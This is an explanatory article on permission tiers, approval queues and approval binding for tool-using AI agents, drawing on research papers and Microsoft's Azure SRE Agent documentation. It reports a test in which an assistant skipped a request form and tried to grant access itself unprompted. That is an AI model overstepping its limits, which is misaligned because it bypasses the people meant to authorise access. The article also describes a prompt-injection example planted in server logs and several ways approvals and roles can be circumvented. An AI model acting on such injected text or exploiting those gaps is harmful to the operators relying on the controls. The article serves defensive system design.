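# Permission tiers and approval queues for AI agents that use tools

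## Agents, tools, roles and queues

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. The tools are ordinary programs outside the model, such as a web search, a database, a mail client or a command line. An agent can send mail or delete a database itself, whereas a chatbot without tools relies on its reader to act on what it writes. Anyone who runs an agent therefore has to decide what it may do and who may instruct it. One design sorts people (and sometimes other agents) into tiers, in which an observer may look, a commander may request actions, and an administrator may approve them and change the settings. Requested actions wait in a queue until someone with the authority approves them.

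*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside programs. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of only reading data.

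### How a tool call works

A language model takes in text and puts out text. To give it tools, a developer writes a host program that stands between the model and everything else. OpenAI, in its guide for developers, divides the exchange between the two into five steps:

1. The host sends the model the user's request along with a definition of each available tool. The definition sets out which arguments the tool takes, often in JSON schema, a notation for specifying the fields of a message.
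2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for one named tool with particular arguments.
3. The host runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The host sends the tool's output back to the model, together with the earlier messages.
5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call and the loop goes round again.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code carries out the operation. To answer a question about last night's errors, for example, a model might call a tool named `read_logs` with a server name and a period of 24 hours as arguments. The code that runs the tool usually belongs to the developer. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which the developer's application executes, from server tools, such as its web search, which Anthropic executes itself. A check in the developer's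 host program can stop a client tool before it runs, but for a server tool the developer has to rely on whatever settings the provider offers.

A model's request for a tool call and the execution of that call are separate events, so an enforcement point, a program outside the model, can allow, hold or refuse each call before it runs. Surapani and colleagues base their whole account of authorization on this step. They treat the model's output as an input to the permission decision, never as the decision itself, on the working assumption that language models are unreliable, though not malicious. Their paper is a narrative review without experiments of its own, but the point needs little experimental support, because a model can write a call to wipe a disk as easily as a call to read a file, and only the host can execute either.

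An enforcement point can check only what the call contains. A call to delete one file states its effect in its arguments. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule against issuing refunds, for example, can't be applied to a call that contains only a position on the screen.

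### Who may ask, and what the agent may do

When people ask what an agent is permitted to do, they often confuse what a given person may ask of it with what the agent may do to other systems. A junior engineer with no right to delete files on a server might be using an agent whose account can delete all of them, while a senior manager might be using an agent that can only read.

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, roles govern what people can do with the agent, while a separate layer governs which cloud resources the agent can reach. The run mode setting determines whether the agent asks for approval before it acts.

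The agent reaches those resources through its own account. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, this account has no permissions until someone assigns it a group of resources, and whoever creates the agent picks one of two permission levels. At the Reader level, the agent can look at resources, logs and measurements. At the Privileged level, it can also change many of them. Despite its name, the Reader level also lets an agent close alerts and update monitoring settings across a whole subscription, because Microsoft assigns that right at both levels.

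When the agent lacks the rights to run a command, it can also ask for an administrator's credentials. If the administrator agrees, the agent runs the failed command again under the administrator's authority. In a long investigation, it keeps using that grant for every operation in the task. The agent's permissions can therefore change during a task, so the "Reader" label in the settings doesn't show everything it may do.

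A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action draws on. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined it as the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability. An agent's action involves several principals at once. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user, the agent and the operator, which is the organisation that deploys the agent and supplies its credentials. Proving the agent's identity does not settle what should happen when a user requests something that the operator's policy prohibits, or when an operator connects tools that a particular user has no right to use.

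### Three tiers and a queue

A role is a named bundle of permissions, and tiers are roles in order from less authority to more. Formal models of roles long predate language models, but observer, commander and administrator are only descriptive labels. They come from no standard, and products use other names. Azure SRE Agent offers a close match:

| Tier | What the tier may do | Nearest role in Azure SRE Agent | Suggested holders |
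|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Look at conversations, logs and incidents | Reader | Auditors, compliance teams |
| Commander | Also talk to the agent and request actions | Standard User | First-line engineers, first responders |
| Administrator | Also approve actions and change settings | Administrator | Operations managers, cloud administrators, incident commanders |

The roles in the table's first column do not match Microsoft's exactly. A person with the job title "incident commander" gets the Administrator role in that product, so "commander" in the table refers to a role with less authority. Microsoft also has a fourth role, the Author, which falls outside the ranking of tiers. An Author may build custom agents and write incident response plans but cannot chat with the agent or approve anything. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation lists only three roles, so a product's makers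 can change the number of tiers.

A command queue connects the tiers by holding proposed actions until they receive the required authorisation. In Microsoft's worked example, an agent finds that an application has an invalid connection to its storage. An engineer with the Standard User role tells it to fix the problem. The agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application, but it has to wait because the engineer's role does not extend to approval. An administrator reviews and approves the plan, and the agent then makes the change with the rights of its own account. The repair involves the previous section's questions about people and systems, because it needs both the administrator's approval and an account with sufficient rights.

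### The payments server

For example, a company's online shop might handle card payments through one server. Its cloud-operations agent has six tools: it can read logs, query a database, delete files, restart a service, run shell commands and change permissions. (A shell command is a line of text that the operating system carries out as if someone had typed it at the machine.) An auditor is the observer, the engineer on night duty is the commander, and the head of operations is the administrator. Log reads and database queries, which the company has limited to reading, run at once. Calls to the other four tools go into the queue. The agent's own account has the rights to use all six tools, since the administrator might approve any of them.

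One night the disk on the payments server is almost full, and the commander asks the agent to free some space. The agent reads the logs and finds that a folder of old log files takes up most of the disk. It calls the deletion tool with the folder's path. The host puts the call in the queue, and the administrator reviews and approves it. The host then deletes the folder, and the agent reports how much space this freed.

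The folder may also contain refund records that the company has to keep. The commander asked only for space, and the model chose to get it by deleting that folder. The agent may also use the shell instead of the deletion tool. One shell command can delete files, restart services and change permissions, and the administrator has to work out what the command would do by reading a line of code.

### Four ideas from computer security

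Computer security researchers had named most of these dangers decades before anyone connected a language model to a server. Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles because it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to audit after a misuse. The company's agent breaks this rule because it only needs to read logs and delete files in one folder to clear old logs, but it can also change permissions.

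Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to find out whether a user can reach a file, one has to check whether the user can change the rule about the file, then whether the user can change the rule about who may change that rule, and so on. By that reasoning, an agent with a tool for changing permissions already holds every permission the tool can grant. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their design principles as absolute, however. They treated a violation as a reason to review the design again.

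Separation of duty is the rule that no party may both request and authorise a sensitive action. David Clark and David Wilson put it at the centre of commercial security in their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their example, different employees authorise a purchase order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so a fraud requires several of them to conspire. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier recommended locks with two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open the lock. An approval queue is an example of what their glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that gives human judgement a chance to intervene.

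Permission tiers alone do not guarantee separation of duty. On the payments server, the commander requests and the administrator approves, so the duties appear to be separate. In Azure SRE Agent, however, the Administrator has full use of the chat and can approve actions, and Microsoft lists no restrictions on the role, so one person can apparently request an action and then approve it.

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example, which he called nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. The company's billing file was in the same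 folder, and a user who had learned its name entered it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file, and the billing data was lost.

Hardy could not attribute the fault to any one line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have. The cloud agent is in the same position as the compiler. The commander may have no right to delete refund records, but the agent's account does, and the server checks only the account.

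Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model takes as an instruction. Servers often log what visitors send them, so a stranger could type into the name field of the payment page that the standard cleanup includes deleting the audit folder. When the agent reads the log, the model might act on that sentence. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which text from a tool is acted on with the authority of the user who set the task. They conclude that the defence depends partly on where and how the host enforces permissions, and that better model training cannot be enough by itself.

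The comparison is more useful for explaining the attack than for finding a cure. Hardy's compiler got the names of its statistics file and the user's file by different routes, so a programmer could attach a different token to each. A model, however, receives the commander's request and the stranger's sentence in one stream of text. A designer also can't just forbid the model to take instructions from what it reads, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. They also describe an agent asked to summarise one issue on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and track faults. If the agent finds that the issue depends on another, it may properly summarise both. In their view, an attack differs from a sensible adjustment in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor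 means of establishing an instruction's source.

### Five positions and two disputes

Researchers and engineers have proposed several ways of limiting an agent like this one. With fixed tiers and a queue, a program outside the model checks each call against the requester's role and holds the consequential ones for approval. Per-task permissions give the agent only the access each task requires. A reviewer model is a second model that approves or refuses the agent's proposed actions. A sandbox limits the files, network and credentials a program can reach, so that a bad call does less harm. Data labels record where each piece of information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it.

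A company can combine permission tiers with an approval queue, but people disagree, mostly about how far it can rely on them. They dispute whether roles stay separate once the agent has open-ended tools, such as a shell or a browser, whose possible effects nobody can list in advance. They also dispute whether approvers, human or machine, catch the dangerous requests among the harmless ones.

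## Fixed roles enforced outside the model

People who favour fixed roles want to decide what an agent may do before it starts work. An administrator lists the tools each role may use, and a short piece of ordinary code checks each call against that list. The code never looks at the model's reasoning or at the web page it has just read, so persuasive text in either can't change the result. The same request from the same person gets the same answer every time. An auditor can also check the list without running the agent, whereas nobody can predict everything a model will do from its prompt.

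Experience with deployed agents supports this distrust of the model. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the access controls for more than 20 agents that help run a large cloud provider's network. Even without an attacker, the agents regularly tried to call tools outside their declared set, because the models hallucinated abilities they didn't have. Malik and colleagues conclude that the system has to refuse anything the rules don't allow.

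### Role-based access control

The formal model behind such lists is role-based access control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed it in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) for companies and civilian agencies, where the organisation owns the data and employees should not pass their access to colleagues as they please. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but can't pass that right on to a nurse.

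In their model a role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a program together with the data it may touch. "Read" is not a transaction, but "read the savings file" is. In a bank, a teller who enters a deposit and a supervisor who enters a correction need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, and what separates them is which program each may run. Three rules cover every action:

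1. A user can run a transaction only if the user has an active role.
2. The user must have authorisation for that role.
3. The role must include that transaction.

The rules set necessary but not sufficient conditions for access, so an organisation can add others. For example, a trainee might hold the supervisor role but not be allowed to perform some of its transactions.

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, wrote the idea out as sets of users (*U*), roles (*R*), permissions (*P*) and sessions (*S*). The relation *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R* records who holds which role, and *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R* records which role carries which permission. A session *s* belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of the roles he or she holds. The session then has these permissions:

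permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, taken over every role *r* active in *s*

Someone with a powerful role can leave it switched off during routine work. Sandhu and colleagues added inheritance and constraints to the basic model. Inheritance gives a senior role every permission of the roles below it. Constraints rule out certain combinations. The most common constraint is mutual exclusion, which prevents a user from holding two conflicting roles, such as purchasing manager and accounts payable manager. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, a version of the model became an American industry standard in 2004.

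Sandhu and colleagues also gave a practical test of whether a system really uses roles. Finding out what a role may do should be about as easy as finding out who holds it. Unix groups fail this test because an auditor can look up a group's members in a file or two but may have to search every folder on the disk to learn what the group can open.

### Three permissions for one action

Sandhu and colleagues took a user to be a human being, for simplicity. With an agent, each call has both a person who asked for something and a program that chose how to do it. A careful design checks both of them, and also sets a ceiling that applies to every agent in the organisation. A call can go ahead only if its tool is in all three sets:

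allowed = (requester's role) ∩ (agent's own permissions) ∩ (organisation's ceiling)

Malik and colleagues compute access similarly, as the overlap between the user's permissions, the agent's role and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open, so an agent can never do more than the person it works for. Microsoft also limits what agents can do through Microsoft Graph, its interface to a company's mail, files and accounts. Agents can request permissions as other applications do, but Microsoft blocks a set of high-risk permissions for agents.

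Suppose the company adds a ceiling to the payments server from the earlier example, so that no agent may change permissions there. The observer can read the agent's past conversations but can't make it call any tools.

| Tool | Observer | Commander | Administrator | Agent's account | Company ceiling | Result when the commander asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs at once |
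| Query database | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs at once |
| Delete files | No | May request | May approve | Yes | Yes | Waits for approval |
| Restart service | No | May request | May approve | Yes | Yes | Waits for approval |
| Run shell command | No | May request | May approve | Yes | Yes | Waits for approval |
| Change permissions | No | May request | May approve | Yes | No | Refused |

An agent clearing disk space may find the log folder locked and try to change the folder's permissions. The host refuses the call, even though the agent's account has the right to make the change and the administrator would have approved it. A stranger who plants a sentence in the logs might get the model to attempt that call, but can't add an entry to the table.

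One weakness of the table is that it has the same rule for deleting old logs and refund records. Another is that a shell command can change permissions, so the table's limits hold only if someone also restricts the shell.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's fault-repair product, Azure SRE Agent, has Reader, Standard User and Administrator roles that resemble the three tiers, and it enforces these roles on the server. A Standard User may see a button that looks usable, but the server rejects the click if the role doesn't cover it. According to Microsoft, a Reader can't ask the agent for a fix even if they have the rights to make the same change to the cloud resources directly. However, someone who owns the agent's Azure resource but has no role on the agent can easily get around these limits, because the website offers to assign them the Administrator role.

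In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and an Administrator approves or denies it, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts without approval. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation described a global setting that defaulted to Review. It advised teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching trusted patterns to Autonomous. Teams now set the mode separately for each scheduled task and each response plan (a set of instructions for one kind of incident). Both default to Autonomous, so a team that wants approvals has to turn them on.

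Review mode holds only operations on Azure infrastructure for approval, so the agent can send an email or post to a Teams channel without asking. For those actions, Microsoft offers separate policies that can allow individual tools, deny them or require approval. Within the infrastructure, according to Microsoft, the agent can run any command that a person could type into Azure's command-line program.

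A list of roles doesn't show how these settings interact. Microsoft's latest role table lets Standard Users create scheduled tasks, which start in Autonomous mode. If the agent's account has the rights and the server makes no further check, a first-line engineer who isn't allowed to approve a restart could schedule one that needs no approval.

The Author role has a similar documented gap. An Author can't connect a code repository through the product's website but can through Azure's general management interface, which checks a different permission. Microsoft says it implemented this split intentionally but calls it surprising and advises against relying on it. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that when two different permissions allow the same operation, a system can't reliably enforce separation between roles.

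### What separation of duty would require

In Azure SRE Agent, an Administrator can approve actions, manage the connectors that link the agent to outside systems and data, and change the agent's settings. One person can therefore connect a new source of information, ask the agent to act on it, and approve the resulting action. An attacker who takes over that person's account can do the same. Whoever creates the agent gets the role automatically.

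Older systems often divided this power. Sandhu and colleagues describe mainframes that let an operator use every resource but reserved permission changes for a security officer, who couldn't use the resources. A similar division for the cloud agent would split the Administrator role between an approver who can't change connectors or settings and a configurator who can't approve actions, and nobody could hold both roles.

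A split like this still lets approvers sign off their own requests. Ferraiolo and Kuhn offer two remedies. Under static separation, nobody who can make requests may hold the approver role. Under dynamic separation, one person may do both jobs but never for the same item. A static rule can be checked from the list of roles alone, while a dynamic rule requires comparing the requester's identity with the approver's each time. Either rule fails if one person has two accounts. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought static rules could cost a business more than the losses they prevented. That seems likely for a night shift of two engineers, where a dynamic rule would let each approve the other's requests.

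Ranking the tiers makes static separation harder. If the administrator inherits everything the commander can do, the administrator can both request and approve, and no constraint can separate the two without breaking the ranking. Sandhu and colleagues noticed this conflict in a project supervisor role that inherits from two mutually exclusive roles, and they left each organisation to decide whether to accept it. A company that doesn't accept it can put the approver role outside the ranking, where Microsoft already puts its Author role.

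### Sorting by tool, object or setting

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for personal agents. One user usually holds all the authority over such an agent, so roles for people are of little use, and the framework sorts tools into tiers instead. Internal tools, such as memory search, run without approval, while external tools, such as file operations and outside services, need the user's consent for each call.

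This approach is simple to explain, but it depends on sorting the tools correctly. Zhu and colleagues let internal tools run without approval because they say these can't affect anything outside the agent. But their list of built-in, pre-authorised tools includes outbound message delivery, which could send private data to the wrong person. They have built the tiers into released software, but they argue for them from design principles rather than measurements.

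*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) keeps roles but checks which tools a role may use separately from which objects a call may touch. The payments table combines the two. In the paper, a matrix of roles and tools holds a 1 where the role may use the tool and a 0 where it may not. A separate check limits the objects on four nested levels, which are customer company, brand, store and user. A store manager may search tickets, for example, but sees only those from their own store. A check like this could limit the night engineer's deletion requests to the log folder and exclude the refund records.

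Pan and Hou's system then adjusts the risk level of each call at runtime. A tool starts at low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The system adds a level for each of several warning signs, such as a call that affects more than ten objects, handles more than five items in a batch or can't be undone. It subtracts a level if the call affects a single object. A total of 2 or more requires approval. Suppose a tool that permanently deletes files starts at medium and no other adjustments apply. Deleting 40 old log files gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which the system caps at 3, so someone has to approve it. Deleting one file gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and runs at once, even if that file holds all the refund records, because the score doesn't account for how important the data is. A tool's author can prevent this by marking the tool as always needing approval.

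The system runs in production with 85 tools, of which 20 require approval. Over four weeks, it raised the risk level unnecessarily for 23 of 1,247 calls that would change something, or 1.84%. Pan and Hou also report that it raised the level for 18.3% of such calls on average. If that average applies to the same calls, about one increase in ten was unnecessary. These figures don't show how many dangerous calls the rules let through. In the paper's controlled experiment, an agent completed 44 of 50 tasks with the new tools and 32 with conventional ones, but the experiment didn't test security.

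Malik and colleagues go further and divide permissions by kind of actor. Their agents may read from core systems and network devices but not write to them. When an agent finds a repair, it hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. High-risk changes need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process. The system also checks each call's tool, function and arguments, so a rule can refuse calls to any environment whose name begins with "prod". Most refusals came from the argument check, which suggests that a table matching roles to tools would have let many of those calls through.

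The paper reports that, in eight months of operation, the system had no unauthorised writes, blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. This is the most substantial record of fixed roles for agents among these designs, but it comes from the people who built the system. The volume of agent activity is also unclear, because the abstract mentions thousands of operations a day for agents and playbooks together, while the results give 450 a day for the agents. The count of unauthorised writes excludes any harmful writes that the rules allowed.

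Tiers can also depend on the setting an agent works in. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests four levels for the Brazilian armed forces. In administrative work, an agent may freely query and combine non-sensitive data, but only to write reports. In strategic work, it sees consolidated intelligence and produces analyses for generals and the defence ministry. In operational work, it proposes courses of action that a commander must approve. In tactical work, it may receive live sensor data but can only issue alerts and suggestions, and people keep direct control of weapons.

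A tactical agent gets some of the most sensitive data but very little freedom to use it, so these levels do not run from less authority to more. This arrangement is sensible because reading and acting carry different dangers. Braga and colleagues offer only a concept. They propose to test a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise, with measures that include how often prompt injection succeeds and how long people take to approve a recommendation.

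### Acting for a user

All of these checks require the receiving system to identify the caller. Microsoft distinguishes delegated access from app-only access. With delegated access, an agent acts for a signed-in user and reads only what that user may read. With app-only access, it works without a user, for example to summarise events overnight. Many developers are tempted to let the agent log in with a shared administrator account because it is quicker.

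In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes what an agent can do when its permissions are too broad. His team was testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and, within seconds, tried to grant the access itself without being told to.

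Vuppala then imagines an employee, Emily, who makes such a request to an agent with a shared administrator account. The application can't tell the agent from a real administrator, so it can't refuse the grant. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The log also shows only a service account, so an investigator can't find out afterwards that Emily made the request or whether anyone approved it.

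Two extensions of OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another, help with this. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent acts for Emily under its own identity, and the system records both names. With Rich Authorization Requests, the agent asks for one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, instead of a broad permission. Emily's employer still has to decide what she may delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision. Vuppala would also allow only a separate service to change access. That service would read the approved details from the stored request and ignore whatever the agent writes.

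The phrase "on behalf of" can describe opposite arrangements. Malik and colleagues require every operation to fall within both the user's permissions and the agent's, so the user's identity limits what the agent can do. Azure SRE Agent can borrow an administrator's permissions, which are likely to be the broadest, so the administrator's identity adds to what the agent can do. Microsoft says the agent does this only if its own permissions fall short. The stricter arrangement requires the user to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues admit causes trouble when an incident happens after hours.

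### Are roles too coarse?

Critics object that a role carries the permissions for a whole job, while an agent needs only those for a task. The night engineer may need to clear one folder once, but the commander role lets the agent request deletions anywhere, every night, for as long as the engineer holds the job. Vuppala advises people to "delegate a task, not a role". Splitting roles into narrower ones soon creates too many to manage. As early as 1996, Sandhu and colleagues wrote that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles.

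Defenders can answer that role-based access control does not require broad permissions. Sandhu and colleagues allowed a permission to cover anything from a whole network to one field of one record. Ferraiolo and Kuhn tied each program to its data so that permissions could be narrow. The company could replace the commander role's general deletion tool with one that removes only log files older than 30 days from one folder. It would still have three roles. Because the rules state only necessary conditions, the company can also set tighter limits for each task within a role.

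Fixed roles work well for tools with a known effect. They take some design work, but Pan and Hou's object limits and the argument checks of Malik and colleagues suggest that companies can do it. Fixed roles work much less well for a shell. The access model of Sandhu and colleagues treats a permission as a bare symbol and leaves the designer to know what it allows, but a single permission to "run a shell command" can cover almost anything the agent's account can do. Their model also leaves out the control of sequences, such as the steps a purchase requisition goes through before it becomes an order. They expected designers to build a separate mechanism for this on top of roles, and an agent's request that waits for approval before it runs needs the same kind of mechanism.

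## Holding consequential actions in a queue for approval

A queue adds the order of steps, which a list of roles leaves out. Asking for approval before an action runs is already common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of approval while they run.

### Why an irreversible action should wait

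People can ignore or revise information that a model produces, but they often can't undo an action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) uses this difference to argue for a checkpoint before execution. If the agent on the payments server misreads a log, someone can correct the mistake in the morning, but nobody can restore refund records that it deletes if the company has no backup. A reviewer may also know something that the agent doesn't, for example that the finance team keeps refund records in a folder of old logs. If the company requires a named person to approve the action, that person can explain the decision later and has a reason to look carefully before agreeing.

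A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Suppose a fraction *p* of deletion requests would destroy something worth *L*, and the approver catches a share *c* of those requests. The queue then saves *p* × *c* × *L* per request on average. If one request in 500 would destroy records worth $50,000 and the approver catches half of these requests, the queue is worthwhile as long as each approval costs less than $50 in staff time and delay. For a cache that the server rebuilds by itself, *L* is close to zero, so requiring approval has little benefit. The saving is also zero if the approver never catches a dangerous request.

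The main objection to approval queues is that they are slow. Fatmi himself points out that agents propose actions much faster than people can review them, so people can't approve everything manually. A full disk might also stop card payments while the request waits for someone to wake up. A company can shorten the queue by making more actions reversible. For example, the deletion tool could move old logs to cheaper storage and erase them after 30 days. The queue would then hold only actions with no reversible substitute, such as paying a supplier or emailing a customer.

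### One deletion, from proposal to record

At 01:40 the agent proposes to delete the folder of old logs. Fatmi's design for Faramesh, his company's program that sits between agents and their tools, includes most of what should happen next.

The program first converts the proposal to a standard form, because the same action can be proposed in many ways. In Fatmi's example, a sentence asks for the payments service to go into production, and two structured calls make the same request with different field names. All three become the same record, with fields such as the operation, the object, the parameters and how far the effects could spread. Without this step, a rule about "prod" might miss a call that says "production". The conversion also drops the agent's explanation. The program then computes a digest of the record, a short string that changes if any part of the record changes.

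Conversion can go wrong if it removes a difference that matters. In Fatmi's example, two emails get the same digest although one has an extra space at the end. Ignoring that space is harmless in an email, but on many systems a file name can end in a space, so the same conversion could treat two different files as one. Whoever writes the converter has to know, for each tool, which differences are safe to ignore.

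The program then applies a decision function:

Eval(action, policy, state) = permit, defer or deny

The policy is the organisation's current set of rules. The state holds facts that change, such as recent spending, the number of recent calls and any approvals. The same three inputs always give the same result. If the program crashes or can't find the policy, the action doesn't run. Here the policy requires an administrator's approval for deletions and the state contains none, so the result is "defer" and the request goes into the queue.

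Pan and Hou's system saves a snapshot of the whole request at this point, including the tool, its parameters, the risk assessment and the specific objects the request refers to. Their tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch", which the system matches to a specific shop before anyone approves. Because the snapshot records the match, an approval an hour later can't apply to a different shop. The agent receives an identifier for the pending request and can carry on with other work, such as finding out what filled the disk. The system notifies the agent once someone decides, and a refusal includes the approver's reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

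At 02:05 the head of operations reads the request and approves it. In Fatmi's design, this doesn't start the deletion. It adds the approval to the state, and the program evaluates the action again:

Eval(deletion, policy, state) = defer

Eval(deletion, policy, state + approval) = permit

The extra evaluation matters if something else has changed during the wait. Suppose the security team suspected a break-in and froze all changes to the server at 01:55. The evaluation at 02:05 then returns "deny", even though the head of operations approved the request without knowing about the freeze. An approver also can't override a prohibition by approving a request. Someone has to change the policy, and the log will record which version applied.

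Pan and Hou put approval after the checks on role, scope and risk, and an approved request resumes from where it stopped. The snapshot preserves the parameters, but if the company withdrew the engineer's role during the wait, the system would detect the change only if it ran those checks again.

A "permit" produces a signed token for one action, and the program that runs the tool must reject any call without a valid token. Fatmi's system also marks the action's digest as used, so duplicates don't run. In his tests, 64 parallel processes sent a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a typical decision took about two milliseconds. Fatmi tested his own system on one machine with artificial requests, and the tools in the test required the token. In a real company, an old script with its own database password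 could bypass the queue. Fatmi's design forbids such routes, but the company still has to find and close them.

Finally, the program adds an entry to its log:

(sequence number, action digest, policy version, state digest, decision, time, digest of the previous entry)

Each log entry includes a digest of the one before it, so altering or removing an old entry breaks the chain. The company can also test a new policy on past actions to see which ones it would have stopped. But the log contains only decisions, so an investigator also needs the server's records to find out whether the deletion succeeded.

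### Tying the approval to the action

Approval binding is a technical guarantee that the action executed is exactly the action approved. Without it, an agent could use the approval for one action to carry out another. Kodathala and colleagues compare it to a European rule for online payments, under which the code a payer enters works only for the amount and payee shown on the screen. They argue that an approval protects an action only if it is tied to exactly that action and an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval.

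A bound approval for the deletion might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | Delete files |
| Arguments | Folder: /logs/payments/2025; include subfolders: yes |
| Target | Payments server 1 |
| Expiry | 02:30 |
| One-time number | 48201977 |
| Digest of the fields above | c41e…9b07 |
| Signature over the digest | Head of operations |

In symbols, with *H* for the function that computes the digest:

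*h* = *H*(tool, arguments, target, expiry, one-time number)

signature = Sign(approver's private key, *h*)

The private key stays on the approver's phone, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Before execution, the gateway (an enforcement point on a separate machine) recomputes the digest from the call it is about to run. It runs the call only if the two digests match, the signature is valid, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used the one-time number before. Kodathala and colleagues use a slightly different arrangement, in which the digest covers the call and its expiry, and the phone signs the digest together with the one-time number. Their gateway also runs its own stored copy of the call, so the agent can't substitute a different one after approval.

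Many products don't bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software packages developers use to build and run agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three kept the approved action fixed, one did so partly, and four allowed it to change after approval. In five mechanisms, one approval could lead to two executions under some conditions. The researchers judged that no runtime produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. These findings describe the runtimes' defaults, and a team can add its own protections.

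The strongest outside design in their attack tests, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, rejected changes made after approval and let each approval work only once. It didn't limit the number of pending requests, but Microsoft's specification doesn't claim that it does.

### Changes after approval

Suppose the head of operations has approved the deletion and the agent then sends a call with a different folder. The digest no longer matches, so the gateway refuses the call, and the agent has to submit a new request. The same happens if the agent only adds a small subfolder, because even a trivial change to the call produces a different digest.

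An approval may also expire before the action runs, for example because the server is unreachable until 02:40. Fatmi then requires a new evaluation, and if the state contains no valid approval, the request goes back to the queue. A short expiry leaves less time for circumstances to change, but it also makes people approve the same action twice. A request that nobody answers should count as refused when it expires. Otherwise, an attacker could get an action through by waiting until everyone is asleep.

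A more ordinary problem is that the network fails after the agent sends an approved call, and the agent sends it again without knowing whether the first attempt worked. A one-time number prevents the second attempt from running. Pan and Hou's system also gives the agent the result of the first attempt. It computes a key from selected fields of each request that would change something, stores the result, and returns that result for any request with the same key over the next 24 hours.

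This can cause errors in routine jobs. If the log folder fills up again that evening, a second request to clear it might produce the same key as the first. The agent would then receive a success message even though nothing had been deleted. A designer can prevent this by including a job number in the key. Fatmi's system also blocks repeats of the same action, but a policy can mark particular actions as repeatable.

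The hardest case is a change on the server itself. At 02:10, a nightly program moves the refund records into the log folder. The approved call still names that folder, so the digest matches, the signature is valid, and the gateway deletes the records. Binding prevents changes to the call, but the call doesn't list the folder's contents.

A second policy check helps only if the state it checks includes the relevant facts. Fatmi's examples of state are counters, budgets and approvals, which would not reveal the new files. The company could instead have the approver sign a list of the files, with a digest of each, and make the tool skip anything that isn't on the list. The list couldn't cover everything on the server, because some logs change every second and the approval would be out of date before anyone had read it, so someone who understands the tool has to decide which facts the approval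 should depend on.

### What the approver sees

Binding doesn't help if the approver misunderstands the action. In many systems the agent writes the description that the approver reads, so an agent under an attacker's influence can leave out the harmful part. Kodathala and colleagues have the gateway write the approval card from the stored call. The card lists every recipient, shows each value as the tool will receive it and marks hidden characters. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box labeled "untrusted".

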